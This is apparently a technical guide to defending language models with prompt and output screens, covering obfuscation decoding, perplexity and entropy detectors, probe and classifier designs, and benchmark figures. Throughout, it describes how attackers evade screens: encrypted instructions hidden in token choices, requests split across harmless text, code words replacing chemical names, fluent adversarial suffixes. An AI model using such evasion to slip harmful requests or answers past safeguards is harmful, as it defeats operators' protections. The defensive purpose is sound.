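Ball and colleagues show that for any generator of harmless prompts with enough variety in its output, there exist a target model and an adversarial generator whose prompts make that target produce harmful output. The adversarial generator runs about as fast as the harmless one, and no screen that runs much faster than the target can tell the two generators' prompts apart. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, however many processors the solver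 has.

The adversarial generator in the proof encrypts a harmful instruction and hides it in the random choices that a language model makes as it picks each next word, so the prompt reads like ordinary text. The key to the encryption comes from the solution to a puzzle of the form

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes. Whoever knows the primes can shrink the exponent first and finish quickly. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square r and take the remainder t times in a row. The attacker chooses t so that the target has time for all the squarings and the screen doesn't. The target then recovers the instruction, while the screen can't even detect that there is one.

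The proof concerns a target built to look for such puzzles in its prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. That is a fair reason not to promise that a screen will catch everything. However, the theorem doesn't estimate what share of real attacks a screen will catch. It also applies only to screens without access to the target's internals, so it doesn't cover a probe that reads activations.

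Disguises that don't need cryptography are the more immediate problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that red-teamers got past an earlier Anthropic input classifier by splitting a harmful request into pieces and scattering them through a longer harmless text. The target model then reassembled the request. A screen can undo some disguises before scoring the prompt, but its designers can't anticipate all of them.

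Disguising a request also makes the target perform worse, because it has to spend effort on decoding. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. A screen that forces attackers to disguise their requests can therefore make the answers less useful, even when it fails to block the requests. Cunningham and colleagues are more worried by the difference between the two scores, since it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance less.

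### When the harm shows only in the answer

Some prompts look harmless but lead the target to give a harmful answer. An input screen can't be expected to block a question about a word puzzle, for example, but the answer may contain a secret. Output screening can catch such answers, unless the attacker has told the target to answer in a code. Anthropic's red-teamers got targets to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, which made some answers impossible to understand without the prompt.

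Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt alone, then judges the prompt and answer together as the target writes the answer. They then reduced the compute it needs in two steps. The two-stage version runs a small classifier on all traffic and passes only about 10% to a larger one. The production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses a probe as the first stage and passes on about 5.5%, which it judges by a weighted average of the scores from the probe and the larger classifier.

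| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Compute, relative to the earlier system | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

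An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Together, the three newer systems had 8 such vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the earlier system's rate, which is decent evidence that judging the answer with its prompt helps. The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. Even the exchange classifier's lead over the earlier system could be luck, since only about four vulnerabilities would be expected in its 226,000 queries at the earlier rate.

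The table is weaker evidence about attacker models, because people did the red-teaming and the subject was narrow. Nobody in that programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the two-stage version, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A trained attacker model might also do better than the table suggests.

Ball and colleagues prove a limit for output screening too, which applies to harm that neither the target nor the screen can assess directly. The limit holds even when the screen reads both the prompt and the answer and runs for longer than the target. They give a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients as an example of harm that is hard to judge. The limit matters less when an expert could recognise the harm from the answer, as with weapons instructions.

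### How a screen changes the number of attempts

Suppose 5% of an attacker's variants beat the target. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker needs an average of 1 / 0.05 = 20 attempts to get the first success. A screen that stops 90% of variants lowers the chance of success per attempt to 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and raises the average to 200 attempts, assuming the screen's errors are independent of which variants would beat the target. If the attacker then learns to pass the screen half the time, the chance rises to 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 and the average falls to 40.

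| Situation | Success per attempt | Expected attempts until success | Expected blocks before success | Chance of success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 5% | 20 | 0 | 40% |
| Screen stops 90% | 0.5% | 200 | 180 | 5% |
| Attacker passes half the time | 2.5% | 40 | 20 | 22% |

The extra attempts cost the attacker very little. Based on what PAIR's successful attacks on Vicuna cost, ten times as many attempts would still cost less than 30 cents. The blocks help the defender more than the added cost does, because even an attacker that has adapted triggers an average of 20 before it succeeds, and a stateful detector can use them as evidence. But an attacker that practises on its own copy of the screen avoids most of these blocks.

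Neither independence assumption is likely to hold exactly. Successes cluster on the easier goals, and the screen's errors probably depend on the disguise. If the variants that beat the target are also the hardest for the screen to detect, the screen might stop 90% of all variants but only 60% of the ones that beat the target. The expected number of attempts would then be 1 / (0.05 × 0.40) = 50, a quarter of the original estimate, even without any learning by the attacker. An operator can check for this by turning the screen off in a test environment, collecting the variants that beat the target, and measuring how many the screen would have stopped.

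## Undoing obfuscation and testing a prompt's statistics

Fixed rules can undo some disguises that a screen would otherwise miss, and they need little enough computation to run on every prompt. The first stage of a screen usually cleans up the characters, decodes any encoding it recognises, and scores both the original and cleaned text. It can also measure how closely the prompt resembles ordinary language, which used to be a good way to find machine-made attacks.

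### Cleaning and decoding

Unicode contains many characters that look alike. If an attacker swaps a Latin letter for its Cyrillic double, a person reads the same word, but a keyword filter no longer matches it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, lists cleaning steps that would suit prompts too. These steps replace look-alike letters using a table, convert curly quotes and unusual dashes to plain ones, strip accents and other marks, delete invisible formatting characters, and shorten runs of spaces. The look-alikes need their own table because Unicode's built-in conversions do not change Cyrillic letters to their Latin doubles.

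The next step is to decode any encoded text. Common encodings include Base64, which writes any data using 64 ordinary characters, and the percent codes found in web addresses. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that a scanner for payment agents caught look-alike letters, invisible characters and HTML codes, but missed Base64 and percent codes because it had no step for decoding them.

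An attacker can also put one encoding inside another, so the screen decodes the text, scans the result, and repeats until nothing changes. It needs a limit, perhaps three rounds and a cap on output size, because each layer takes time and a small compressed file can expand enormously. Text that still looks encoded at the limit is unusual enough to flag.

Base64 is hard to recognise reliably because any four-letter English word is valid Base64. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), a study of personal data in web traffic, treats a string as Base64 only if it fits a strict pattern and decodes to mostly printable text. The word "word" fails the second test because it decodes to three bytes that don't form readable text.

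A detector has to remove invisible characters before decoding, because one in the middle of a Base64 string can make decoding fail. It has to decode before lowercasing the text or turning digits back into the letters they resemble, because Base64 treats "A", "a" and "4" as different characters.

Each step can also damage legitimate text:

| Step | What it undoes | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
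| Replace look-alike letters | Foreign letters hidden in a Latin word | Real Russian or Greek: Russian "сор" (litter) becomes "cop" |
| Simplify characters and strip accents | Stylised letters, added marks | Mathematical symbols and accented words: German "schön" (beautiful) becomes "schon" (already) |
| Delete invisible characters | Breaks inside a word | Persian spelling, and emoji built from several parts |
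| Shorten runs of spaces | Padding | Indentation, which has meaning in Python code |
| Decode percent codes | Words written as character codes | Plus signs, if the decoder turns them into spaces, so "C++" becomes "C" |
| Decode Base64 | Readable text stored as code | Keys, images and other data that happen to fit the pattern |
| Turn digits into letters | Deliberate misspellings | Order numbers, part codes, prices |

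The Unicode Consortium recommends its mildest conversion, NFC, for general text. It warns that two stronger ones, NFKC and NFKD, lose information and are most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers. Its *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020) gives the example of mathematics, where two styles of the same letter can mean different things. A screen should therefore clean a copy of the prompt and pass the original to the target.

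An encoded string is weak evidence of an attack. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs disguised attacks with harmless requests of the same form, such as decoding a Base64 greeting or explaining why spaces appear as %20 in web addresses. A rule that blocked every encoded string would block both requests, along with a lot of ordinary programming work.

### Scoring both versions

Cleaning can remove evidence of harm as well as reveal it. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence in which the target restates each disguised request in plain words before a safety classifier reads it. The classifiers blocked 97.4% of harmful requests written plainly, but only 43.4% of the same requests wrapped in code. Once the target had restated the wrapped requests, the classifiers blocked only 18 to 27%, because turning the code into prose had removed what identified the requests as harmful.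 Several of the steps in the table also lose content, though exact decoding, as with Base64, does not.

Scoring the original prompt as well as the restated one stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker eleven ways to obfuscate each request and counted a success if any of them worked. Attacks on two undefended targets succeeded for 89% and 94% of requests. With restating and the strongest classifier, the rates were 68% and 70%. When the classifier also read the original text, success fell to between 43% and 69%, depending on the classifier and target, but refusals of harmless requests rose to between 83% and 91% for most classifiers. The researchers had picked harmless requests that look suspicious, and the undefended targets already refused 26% and 60% of them, so refusal rates should be much lower for ordinary traffic. Still, no combination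 they tried brought attack success down to 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of these harmless requests.

Text-only classifiers need images to be transcribed first. They blocked none of the requests that Zhang and colleagues had drawn as images, but blocked between 67% and 90% once the target model had transcribed them. Transcription also made the classifiers block more harmless images. One classifier's block rate rose by 70 percentage points on attacks and 9 points on harmless images, while another's rose by 84 and 69 points. An operator that accepts images should measure how many more harmless images its own classifier blocks before relying on transcription.

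Rules alone can catch some malicious text. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited a detector they had built. Its rule engine cleans each input, applies seven decoders, and runs 93 patterns on the original text and three other versions of it. It caught 61.05% of malicious inputs and flagged 6.05% of harmless ones, with a median time of 0.63 milliseconds. These figures are probably optimistic because the pair developed the detector on the same 5,000 inputs. A different rule module inside their full pipeline caught 83.53% of malicious inputs but flagged 52.66% of harmless ones, so the false positive rate depends heavily on the rules chosen.

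Testing extra versions of a prompt also adds chances for a false alarm, as extra tool calls do for an agent, so the operator has to measure the false positive rate on the combined result.

When a passage is decoded, it is worth recording that it was encoded. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a screen that labels decoded text before passing it to a classifier. It is also best not to clean the classifier's training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that cleaning the training texts removed the disguised examples the detector needed to learn from, but cleaning new texts at the time of use worked well.

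Published results for deciphering prompts look better when the attacker can't choose its technique. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that deciphers prompts before judging them, and reports that it stopped 94.05% of jailbreaks made with known techniques. An attacker model that can switch techniques after a failure would probably succeed more often, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where averaging over single disguises understated the attacker's success about fourfold.

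### Perplexity

Instead of looking for known disguises, a screen can measure how predictable the text is. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a text of n tokens:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) )

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely choices. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

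Perplexity filtering worked well against the first automated attacks. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, adds a string of tokens to the end of a request and keeps changing them until the target complies. The method doesn't reward readable text, so the added string usually looks like noise. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a perplexity filter with five models, and at most 1% of GCG prompts got past it on any of them.

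They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. The filter detects odd text regardless of what it asks for. It also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions. Small errors can cause this, especially in short prompts. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60 under GPT-2, an early language model, and doubling the last letter raises it to 1,044.97. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red teaming, cites a finding by Alon and Kamfonas that relying on perplexity alone can produce many false positives.

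Unlike GCG, a trained attacker model builds its prompts from likely words, so other language models also assign them high probability and a perplexity filter is less likely to catch them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in Google's tests of its Gemini models, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

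Even GCG-style suffixes can have low perplexity. Jain and colleagues found that the optimiser of the time struggled to make a suffix both readable and effective, but *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports an adaptive attack whose prompts had a perplexity well below that of natural ones. Low perplexity is therefore no evidence that a prompt is harmless. It is still worth checking the original text for high perplexity, because the check takes little compute and old attack tools remain available.

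Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average negative log probability of 3, followed by 20 strange ones with an average of 9. The overall average is only 3.6. Windowed perplexity divides the prompt into short stretches, computes the average for each, and uses the highest. In this example, the highest would be 9 if a window fell entirely within the suffix.

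The window length is a compromise, because a short window is sensitive to a single typo or rare name, while a long one mixes the suffix with the text around it. Jain and colleagues chose ten tokens. Their windowed filter was harder to evade than the plain one, but it flagged an average of 8.9% of ordinary instructions, and over 16% with one of the five models.

### Adding up small changes

A fluent suffix may contain no strange stretch, only a run of tokens that are each slightly unusual. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) presents CPD Online, a method that adds these small differences together. It comes from change-point detection, the branch of statistics for finding when a series starts to behave differently.

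CPD Online uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before seeing it:

H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The detector compares each entropy with those in the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the target. It subtracts their median and divides by a measure of their usual spread, which gives a standardised value z_t. It then keeps a running sum:

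W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The sum starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a stretch of unsuspicious text can't offset the evidence of a later attack. Subtracting the slack k at every token makes the detector less sensitive. The detector raises an alarm when the sum W_t reaches a chosen level h.

For example, take six tokens with k = 0 and an alarm level of 3:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
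|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised entropy z_t | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Running sum W_t | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The sum passes 3 at the sixth token, although no single value is above 1.2. The detector estimates that the change began just after the sum was last at zero, here at token 3, one token before the jump. With k = 0.5, the sum would have reached only 1.7 and triggered no alarm.

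Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The 1,012 adversarial prompts came from five attacks: 200 each from GCG, AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA, 312 from AdvPrompter and 100 from BEAST. All but GCG aim for more natural text. The 1,012 harmless prompts, half of them from a multilingual set of questions, were chosen to have a similar spread of perplexity to the fluent attacks, so that whole-prompt perplexity could not tell them apart.

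The paper reports F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. CPD Online scored between 0.77 and 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed perplexity result on each model. It was clearly ahead on three models, modestly ahead on two, and level on Vicuna-7B. Half the test prompts are attacks, so flagging every prompt would score 0.67, which makes these scores less impressive than they look.

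The running sum seems to account for most of the gain. With it, F1 on LLaMA-2-7B was 0.82 using entropy and 0.87 using each token's negative log probability, the quantity behind perplexity. Scoring tokens individually gave 0.70 for entropy and 0.73 for log probability. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

False positives are a serious problem. In a separate test with 724 attacks, CPD Online caught 84% but flagged 29% of harmless prompts, while windowed perplexity caught 82% and flagged 37%. When the harmless prompts were chosen to have about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, CPD Online flagged 18% of them and windowed perplexity flagged 99%. CPD Online's running sum works better on unusual traffic, but 18% is still too many harmless prompts for an operator to block.

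CPD Online's lead over windowed perplexity also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one family of attacks and tested on that family. With k = 0, CPD Online's average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, and windowed perplexity's was between 0.47 and 0.51. These tests contained far more harmless prompts than attacks, which lowers F1 for both methods, so the difference between their scores matters more than the scores themselves.

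The method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide. In the published version, the target model computes them as it reads the prompt, so an alarm can stop the answer but doesn't keep the prompt from reaching the target. A separate small model could do the calculation first, though its accuracy would need testing. The study covers only suffixes added to a user's request, not prompt injections or attacks like PAIR that rewrite the whole prompt.

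Alshaalan and Rodrigues also used the score to decide which prompts to send to a slower classifier, Llama Guard. This avoided 42.2% of the calls to one version of the classifier without lowering F1. However, every attack in that test had a suffix. In real traffic, a fluent role-play prompt could score low and skip the classifier that might have caught it. It seems safer to add checks for high-scoring prompts than to skip them for low-scoring ones.

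### Rebuilding the prompt

DoubtProbe looks for trouble in how a prompt is put together. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, start from the idea that a disguised request scatters its harmful content across code, lists or odd instructions, and that this content tends to get lost when someone summarises the prompt. The structural check has three steps, each done by a language model:

1. Break the prompt into labelled parts, such as instructions and pieces of content.
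2. Rebuild the prompt from those parts alone, without seeing the original.
3. Compare the two prompts and flag the original if something important is missing or has become vague.

DoubtProbe can catch a disguised request even if the model in the first step misses the harmful part, because the rebuilt prompt will then lack that part and the comparison can show the difference. A separate semantic check looks for harmful intent in the original prompt, and DoubtProbe blocks the prompt if either check flags it.

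The researchers used Qwen2.5-72B for both checks and as the target. The table gives attack success rates for CodeAttack prompts, most of which hide requests in code; prompts PAIR had produced earlier; and DAN prompts, which are role-play jailbreaks.

| Prompts | No defence | Structural check only | Semantic check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
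| PAIR | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| DAN | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |

The structural check works very well against code but is almost useless against role-play. PAIR's prompts are the closest of the three to what an attacker model writes, and on them the semantic check alone did as well as the full system. A defender worried mainly about fluent variants would gain little from the structural check.

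DoubtProbe refused 2.2% of ordinary instructions and 1.6% of harmless ones that look suspicious. With Llama-3.1-70B in place of Qwen, the rates were 6.8% and 2.3%. DoubtProbe's comparison with other defences may be unreliable, because Llama Guard 3 refused 83% of the same ordinary instructions, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than normal behaviour for a safety classifier. Long documents and pasted logs might lose more information than short instructions when rebuilt, causing more false alarms.

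DoubtProbe added only 5% to response time in a test on ten prompts, because it runs while the target model is writing. The operator holds back the answer until the checks finish. An agent would also have to hold back its tool actions, but the researchers didn't test agents or prompt injection. Despite the small delay, each prompt needs several extra calls to a large model, so DoubtProbe is better suited to prompts that a check using less computation has already marked as odd.

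Attackers that could react to the full system did better than the stored prompts. PAIR, with a 13-billion-parameter attacker, succeeded on 10% of goals, and AutoDAN-GA, a genetic search, succeeded on 22%.

### What gets past this stage

A request that an attacker has reworded is hard for these tools to detect, because it contains nothing to decode and reads like normal text. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies jailbreak techniques, also lists requests in languages with little training data, and instructions placed in code comments, data fields or uploaded files. A screen can read the comments and fields as ordinary text. However, it has no rule for a private code that the prompt itself explains to the target, and it can't find a request split over several turns by checking only one of them.

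In the code-word example, this stage would probably have let attempts 6 to 8 through, so passing it should count as only very weak evidence that a prompt is harmless.

Failing a statistical test doesn't prove that a prompt is an attack, because typos, code and foreign languages often look odd too. The screen should block a prompt at this point only if the decoded text contains something the operator would have blocked in plain language. Otherwise, it should pass the original and decoded prompts, a note of what it decoded, and the statistical scores to a trained classifier, which can weigh them with the meaning of the request.

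## Choosing and training a prompt classifier

A prompt classifier learns from examples, so it can catch reworded requests that decoding rules and statistical tests miss. Its developer labels a set of adversarial and harmless prompts and trains a model on them to score new prompts. The type of model affects the delay and the amount of training data needed. The choice of examples probably matters more, because a classifier trained on poorly chosen ones recognises little beyond old attacks.

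### From labelled prompts to a score

Many small classifiers use an encoder, a language model that turns a whole text into numbers but doesn't generate text. The developer adds a final layer that converts those numbers into a score, then trains the model on labelled prompts. A model that generates text can also classify prompts if the developer uses only the relative probabilities it assigns to two possible answers. Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier from Mistral, works this way.

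Each input to the classifier in *Shieldstral* (2026) contains an instruction about how strict to be, a yes/no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content itself. The model computes raw scores z_yes and z_no for the two answers, and a formula turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score s depends only on the difference between the raw scores. If z_yes is 2 higher than z_no, s is 0.88. Mistral uses a threshold of 0.5, but an operator can choose another. Raising it causes fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through. If the classifier gives attacks lower scores than harmless prompts, no threshold will separate them correctly.

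Because the question is part of the input, an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. A tool for security researchers and a mental-health service can use different questions for the same message. The wording of the question is then part of the detector, so the operator has to test it too.

Mistral used about 54.1 million training samples, most of them from public datasets. Many public labels are wrong, so the company had another language model check them and dropped samples where the model disagreed with the label. This removes mistakes, but probably also some well-disguised attacks, since these can fool the checking model too. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM hired people from diverse backgrounds to label examples for its classifier, Granite Guardian, then added synthetic data from red-teaming its older models.

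A developer that runs its own attacker model knows the goal behind every prompt, so it only has to check that each prompt still serves that goal.

### Three designs compared

A small dedicated classifier does one job quickly. The alternatives are to use a general model as a reviewer or to train a linear classifier on a language model's internal features.

A reviewer reads the prompt along with written instructions and gives a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about it. Its main advantage is flexibility, which Cyril (2026) weighs against reliability and portability in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*. But a reviewer may also follow instructions planted in the prompt. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes one reviewer's policy, which tells it never to follow instructions inside the message. A reviewer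 can still disobey that policy, just as a target can disobey its own rules.

PIShield applies a linear classifier to prompt injection. An email or web page that an agent reads as data mostly contains information, while an injection contains an instruction. A model trained to follow instructions has to recognise them, so Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, looked for signs of that recognition inside the model. Their detector has four steps:

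1. Put the outside content into an ordinary chat message to an open model, by default Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
2. Run the model over the message once, without generating an answer.
3. Take the activations for the last token at one chosen layer, which form a list of numbers h.
4. Compute the probability of an injection, and flag the content if it is above 0.5.

The probability comes from logistic regression:

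p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training sets only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged, so 20,000 examples were enough. Half were harmless passages, and half were similar passages with an instruction inserted. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one most accurate on examples they had set aside. No layer worked well in a version of Llama that had never learned to follow instructions, which supports their explanation.

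Anthropic's probe uses the target model's own activations, but PIShield can run on a separate open model and screen content before it reaches a closed target. This requires one extra pass through the open model for each piece of content.

Zou and colleagues compared PIShield with eight other detectors on six sets of harmless data and eight sets of injections. The table shows averages for five of the nine detectors.

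| Detector | Design | Harmless inputs flagged | Injections missed | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | Small classifier | 40.3% | 8.7% | 0.012 s |
| ProtectAI-deberta | Small classifier | 10.1% | 75.9% | 0.012 s |
| PIGuard | Small classifier | 0.7% | 70.2% | 0.013 s |
| PromptArmor | General model as reviewer | 1.3% | 45.9% | 1.044 s |
| PIShield | Linear classifier on features | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.033 s |

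PIShield's maker produced the results in its row, and a competitor produced the others. The differences in delay are still large enough to matter. For an agent that reads 50 tool results one after another, PromptArmor would add about 52 seconds, PIShield less than 2, and Prompt Guard about 0.6.

Prompt Guard detected almost every example in six of the eight injection sets, but it flagged 93% of the harmless inputs in one dataset. Zou and colleagues found no threshold that kept both missed injections and false alarms low across the four datasets of short texts. They cite a 2024 release, so later versions may perform differently.

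Detectors with a short input limit raise more false alarms on long documents. For these detectors, the researchers split long documents into segments and counted a document as flagged if any segment was flagged.

PIShield's impressive average results probably overstate its accuracy. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag harmless instructions that belong in the data. Work emails and software manuals are full of such instructions, so the false positive rate in an email assistant is likely to exceed 0.5%. In the two sets of long documents, the researchers inserted the same malicious instruction three times, which gave the detector more malicious text to find. Two existing attack collections, TaskTracker and CyberSecEval2, provide better evidence. PIShield missed 6% of the attacks in TaskTracker and 2% in CyberSecEval2. It also did well in the researchers' own test with an adaptive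 attacker.

PIShield is not suited to detecting jailbreaks in user messages, because nearly every user message is an instruction. To detect these jailbreaks, an operator needs a classifier that considers what the instruction asks for.

### Current products and their figures

Shieldstral and its closest competitors look for many kinds of harmful content, including jailbreaks. Mistral announced Shieldstral in August 2026 with open weights, and says it runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory (*Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). The F1 scores below are Mistral's own, from *Shieldstral 1.0*, and cover prompts only.

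| Classifier | Parameters | WildGuardTest | ToxicChat | Aegis v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 88.1% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | 87.3% | 79.8% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.2% | 75.6% | 84.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | 84.4% | 72.2% | 86.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 74.3% | 51.0% | 71.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 46.0% | 62.4% | 65.8% |

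Shieldstral clearly leads only on ToxicChat, which contains real prompts from a public chatbot. On the other two sets, the top four classifiers score within four points of each other. Mistral used a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma, which might do better with a different one.

An operator can't work out a classifier's false positive rate from its F1 score alone. Roughly 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, according to Artificial Analysis. At that share, an F1 of 84.1% could mean that a classifier misses 16% of toxic prompts and flags 1.2% of harmless ones, or that it misses 5% and flags 2.3%. The second classifier would be safer, but it would wrongly flag nearly twice as many harmless prompts. False positives matter even more when attacks are rare, because most flags may then fall on harmless prompts.

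GPT-OSS-Safeguard reasons about a written policy before it answers. On policies that Shieldstral's training hadn't covered, it scored an F1 of 94.1%, against 91.3% for Shieldstral. Mistral, which develops Shieldstral, designed that test, so a competitor's lead on it is fairly credible. The reasoning takes longer, though, so this larger model is better suited to doubtful prompts than to all traffic.

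Artificial Analysis compared many of these classifiers on 7,232 prompts and included IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian 4.1. The company partnered with NVIDIA, which makes the Nemotron models in the comparison, but says it carried out the analysis independently. Its method is worth copying because it measured the share of harmful prompts caught separately from the share of harmless prompts allowed, and timed each classifier on the same 450 prompts. But it sent one request at a time to very fast hardware, so an operator with a busy service or slower machines should expect longer delays.

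Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and GPT-OSS-Safeguard all need a policy from the operator, and Artificial Analysis wrote one for each. The same models could score differently with another operator's policy.

All these test sets include plainly worded harmful requests, which the target model would often refuse by itself. The scores therefore don't measure how well a classifier would catch the attacks that succeed against an operator's own target model.

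### Screening a prompt as it grows

A classifier that gives one score to a long prompt can overlook a few malicious sentences among many harmless ones. It could instead score the prompt after each sentence, so a five-sentence prompt gets five scores. The detector flags the prompt as soon as one score reaches the threshold.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) tested several defences, including a detector that works on sentences and partial prompts. Their attackers present requests for personalised phishing emails as ordinary writing tasks. An attacker may first ask for a summary of someone's interests, then for a message in a familiar style, and finally for a link. None of these is suspicious alone, so a classifier that judged each sentence separately could miss the attack. If the classifier also scores the prompt as it grows, the score can rise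 as these parts are combined.

If the developer labels every partial version of a malicious prompt as malicious, the classifier also learns to flag the prompt's harmless opening. It's better to apply that label only from the sentence where a person could first recognise the malicious purpose, though people will sometimes disagree about which sentence that is.

Each extra score also adds a chance of a false alarm, though probably a small one, because overlapping texts tend to get similar scores. Because partial versions of a prompt overlap, the developer should keep them all in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the test will contain near-copies of training examples and overstate accuracy. Operators should also ask what share of complete harmless prompts the detector flags at any point, because that is the false-alarm rate users will experience.

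### Learning the style of attacks instead of their purpose

A classifier can do well on known attacks just by learning what they look like. The PIShield comparison shows signs of this. The table gives the share of injections that each of four detectors missed. The researchers built Dolly-P and BoolQ-P by inserting instructions into ordinary data in eight ways, and the other two sets are existing collections.

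| Detector | Dolly-P | BoolQ-P | TaskTracker | CyberSecEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-deberta | 100% | 100% | 68% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% | 44% |
| PIGuard | 100% | 100% | 3% | 36% |
| PIShield | 0% | 0% | 6% | 2% |

InjecGuard caught every TaskTracker attack but missed every attack in two other sets. Its training examples may have resembled the TaskTracker attacks, but the comparison can't establish that, and such extreme results might also come from how the researchers ran the competing systems. PIShield's training data resembled Dolly-P and BoolQ-P, since the researchers made all three by inserting instructions into harmless text. PIShield also missed few attacks in the two existing collections, which suggests that it learned something more general.

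To test for this problem, the developer leaves a whole family of attacks out of training and measures recall on that family. With prompts from PAIR, TAP and a model like AdvPrompter, the developer would train on two families and test on the third, then repeat with each of the other two left out. If recall is 96% on familiar families and 60% on the one left out, the 60% is the better estimate of recall on prompts from a new attacker model.

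Splitting the prompts randomly into training and test sets hides the drop in the classifier's performance, because variants written for the same goal share much of their text and end up in both sets. The developer should therefore also keep all prompts for the same goal in one set.

The same shortcut also makes classifiers block harmless prompts. An administrator who asks how to recognise a phishing email uses the vocabulary of phishing, and a developer who asks why an injection worked may paste the whole injection. In tests by Zou and colleagues, Prompt Guard flagged 53% of harmless inputs from MMLU, a set of exam questions. XSTest, a public test set, can be used to check for this error. It has 250 safe prompts that contain words common in unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts. Operators should write a similar set for their own field, especially if their customers work in security.

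A low false positive rate doesn't prove that a classifier can identify a prompt's purpose, either. PIGuard, designed to reduce wrongful blocks, flagged only 0.7% of harmless inputs but missed most of the injections.

The remedy is to include harmful and harmless prompts in every style, so that style no longer predicts the label. For the code-word example, the training data might include these pairs:

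| Style | Seeks the secret | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Asks for the code word | Asks how to choose a good code word |
| Fictional scene | Has a character reveal the code word | Has a character forget a password |
| Encoded text | Contains a request for the code word | Contains a greeting |
| Word puzzle | Asks for clues to the code word | Asks for clues to a word the user chose |

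Without the harmless column, the classifier could classify every fictional example correctly by flagging all fiction, but it would then block novelists. This is more likely if the prompts come from a single attacker model, especially one that relies on fiction as heavily as Tava's did.

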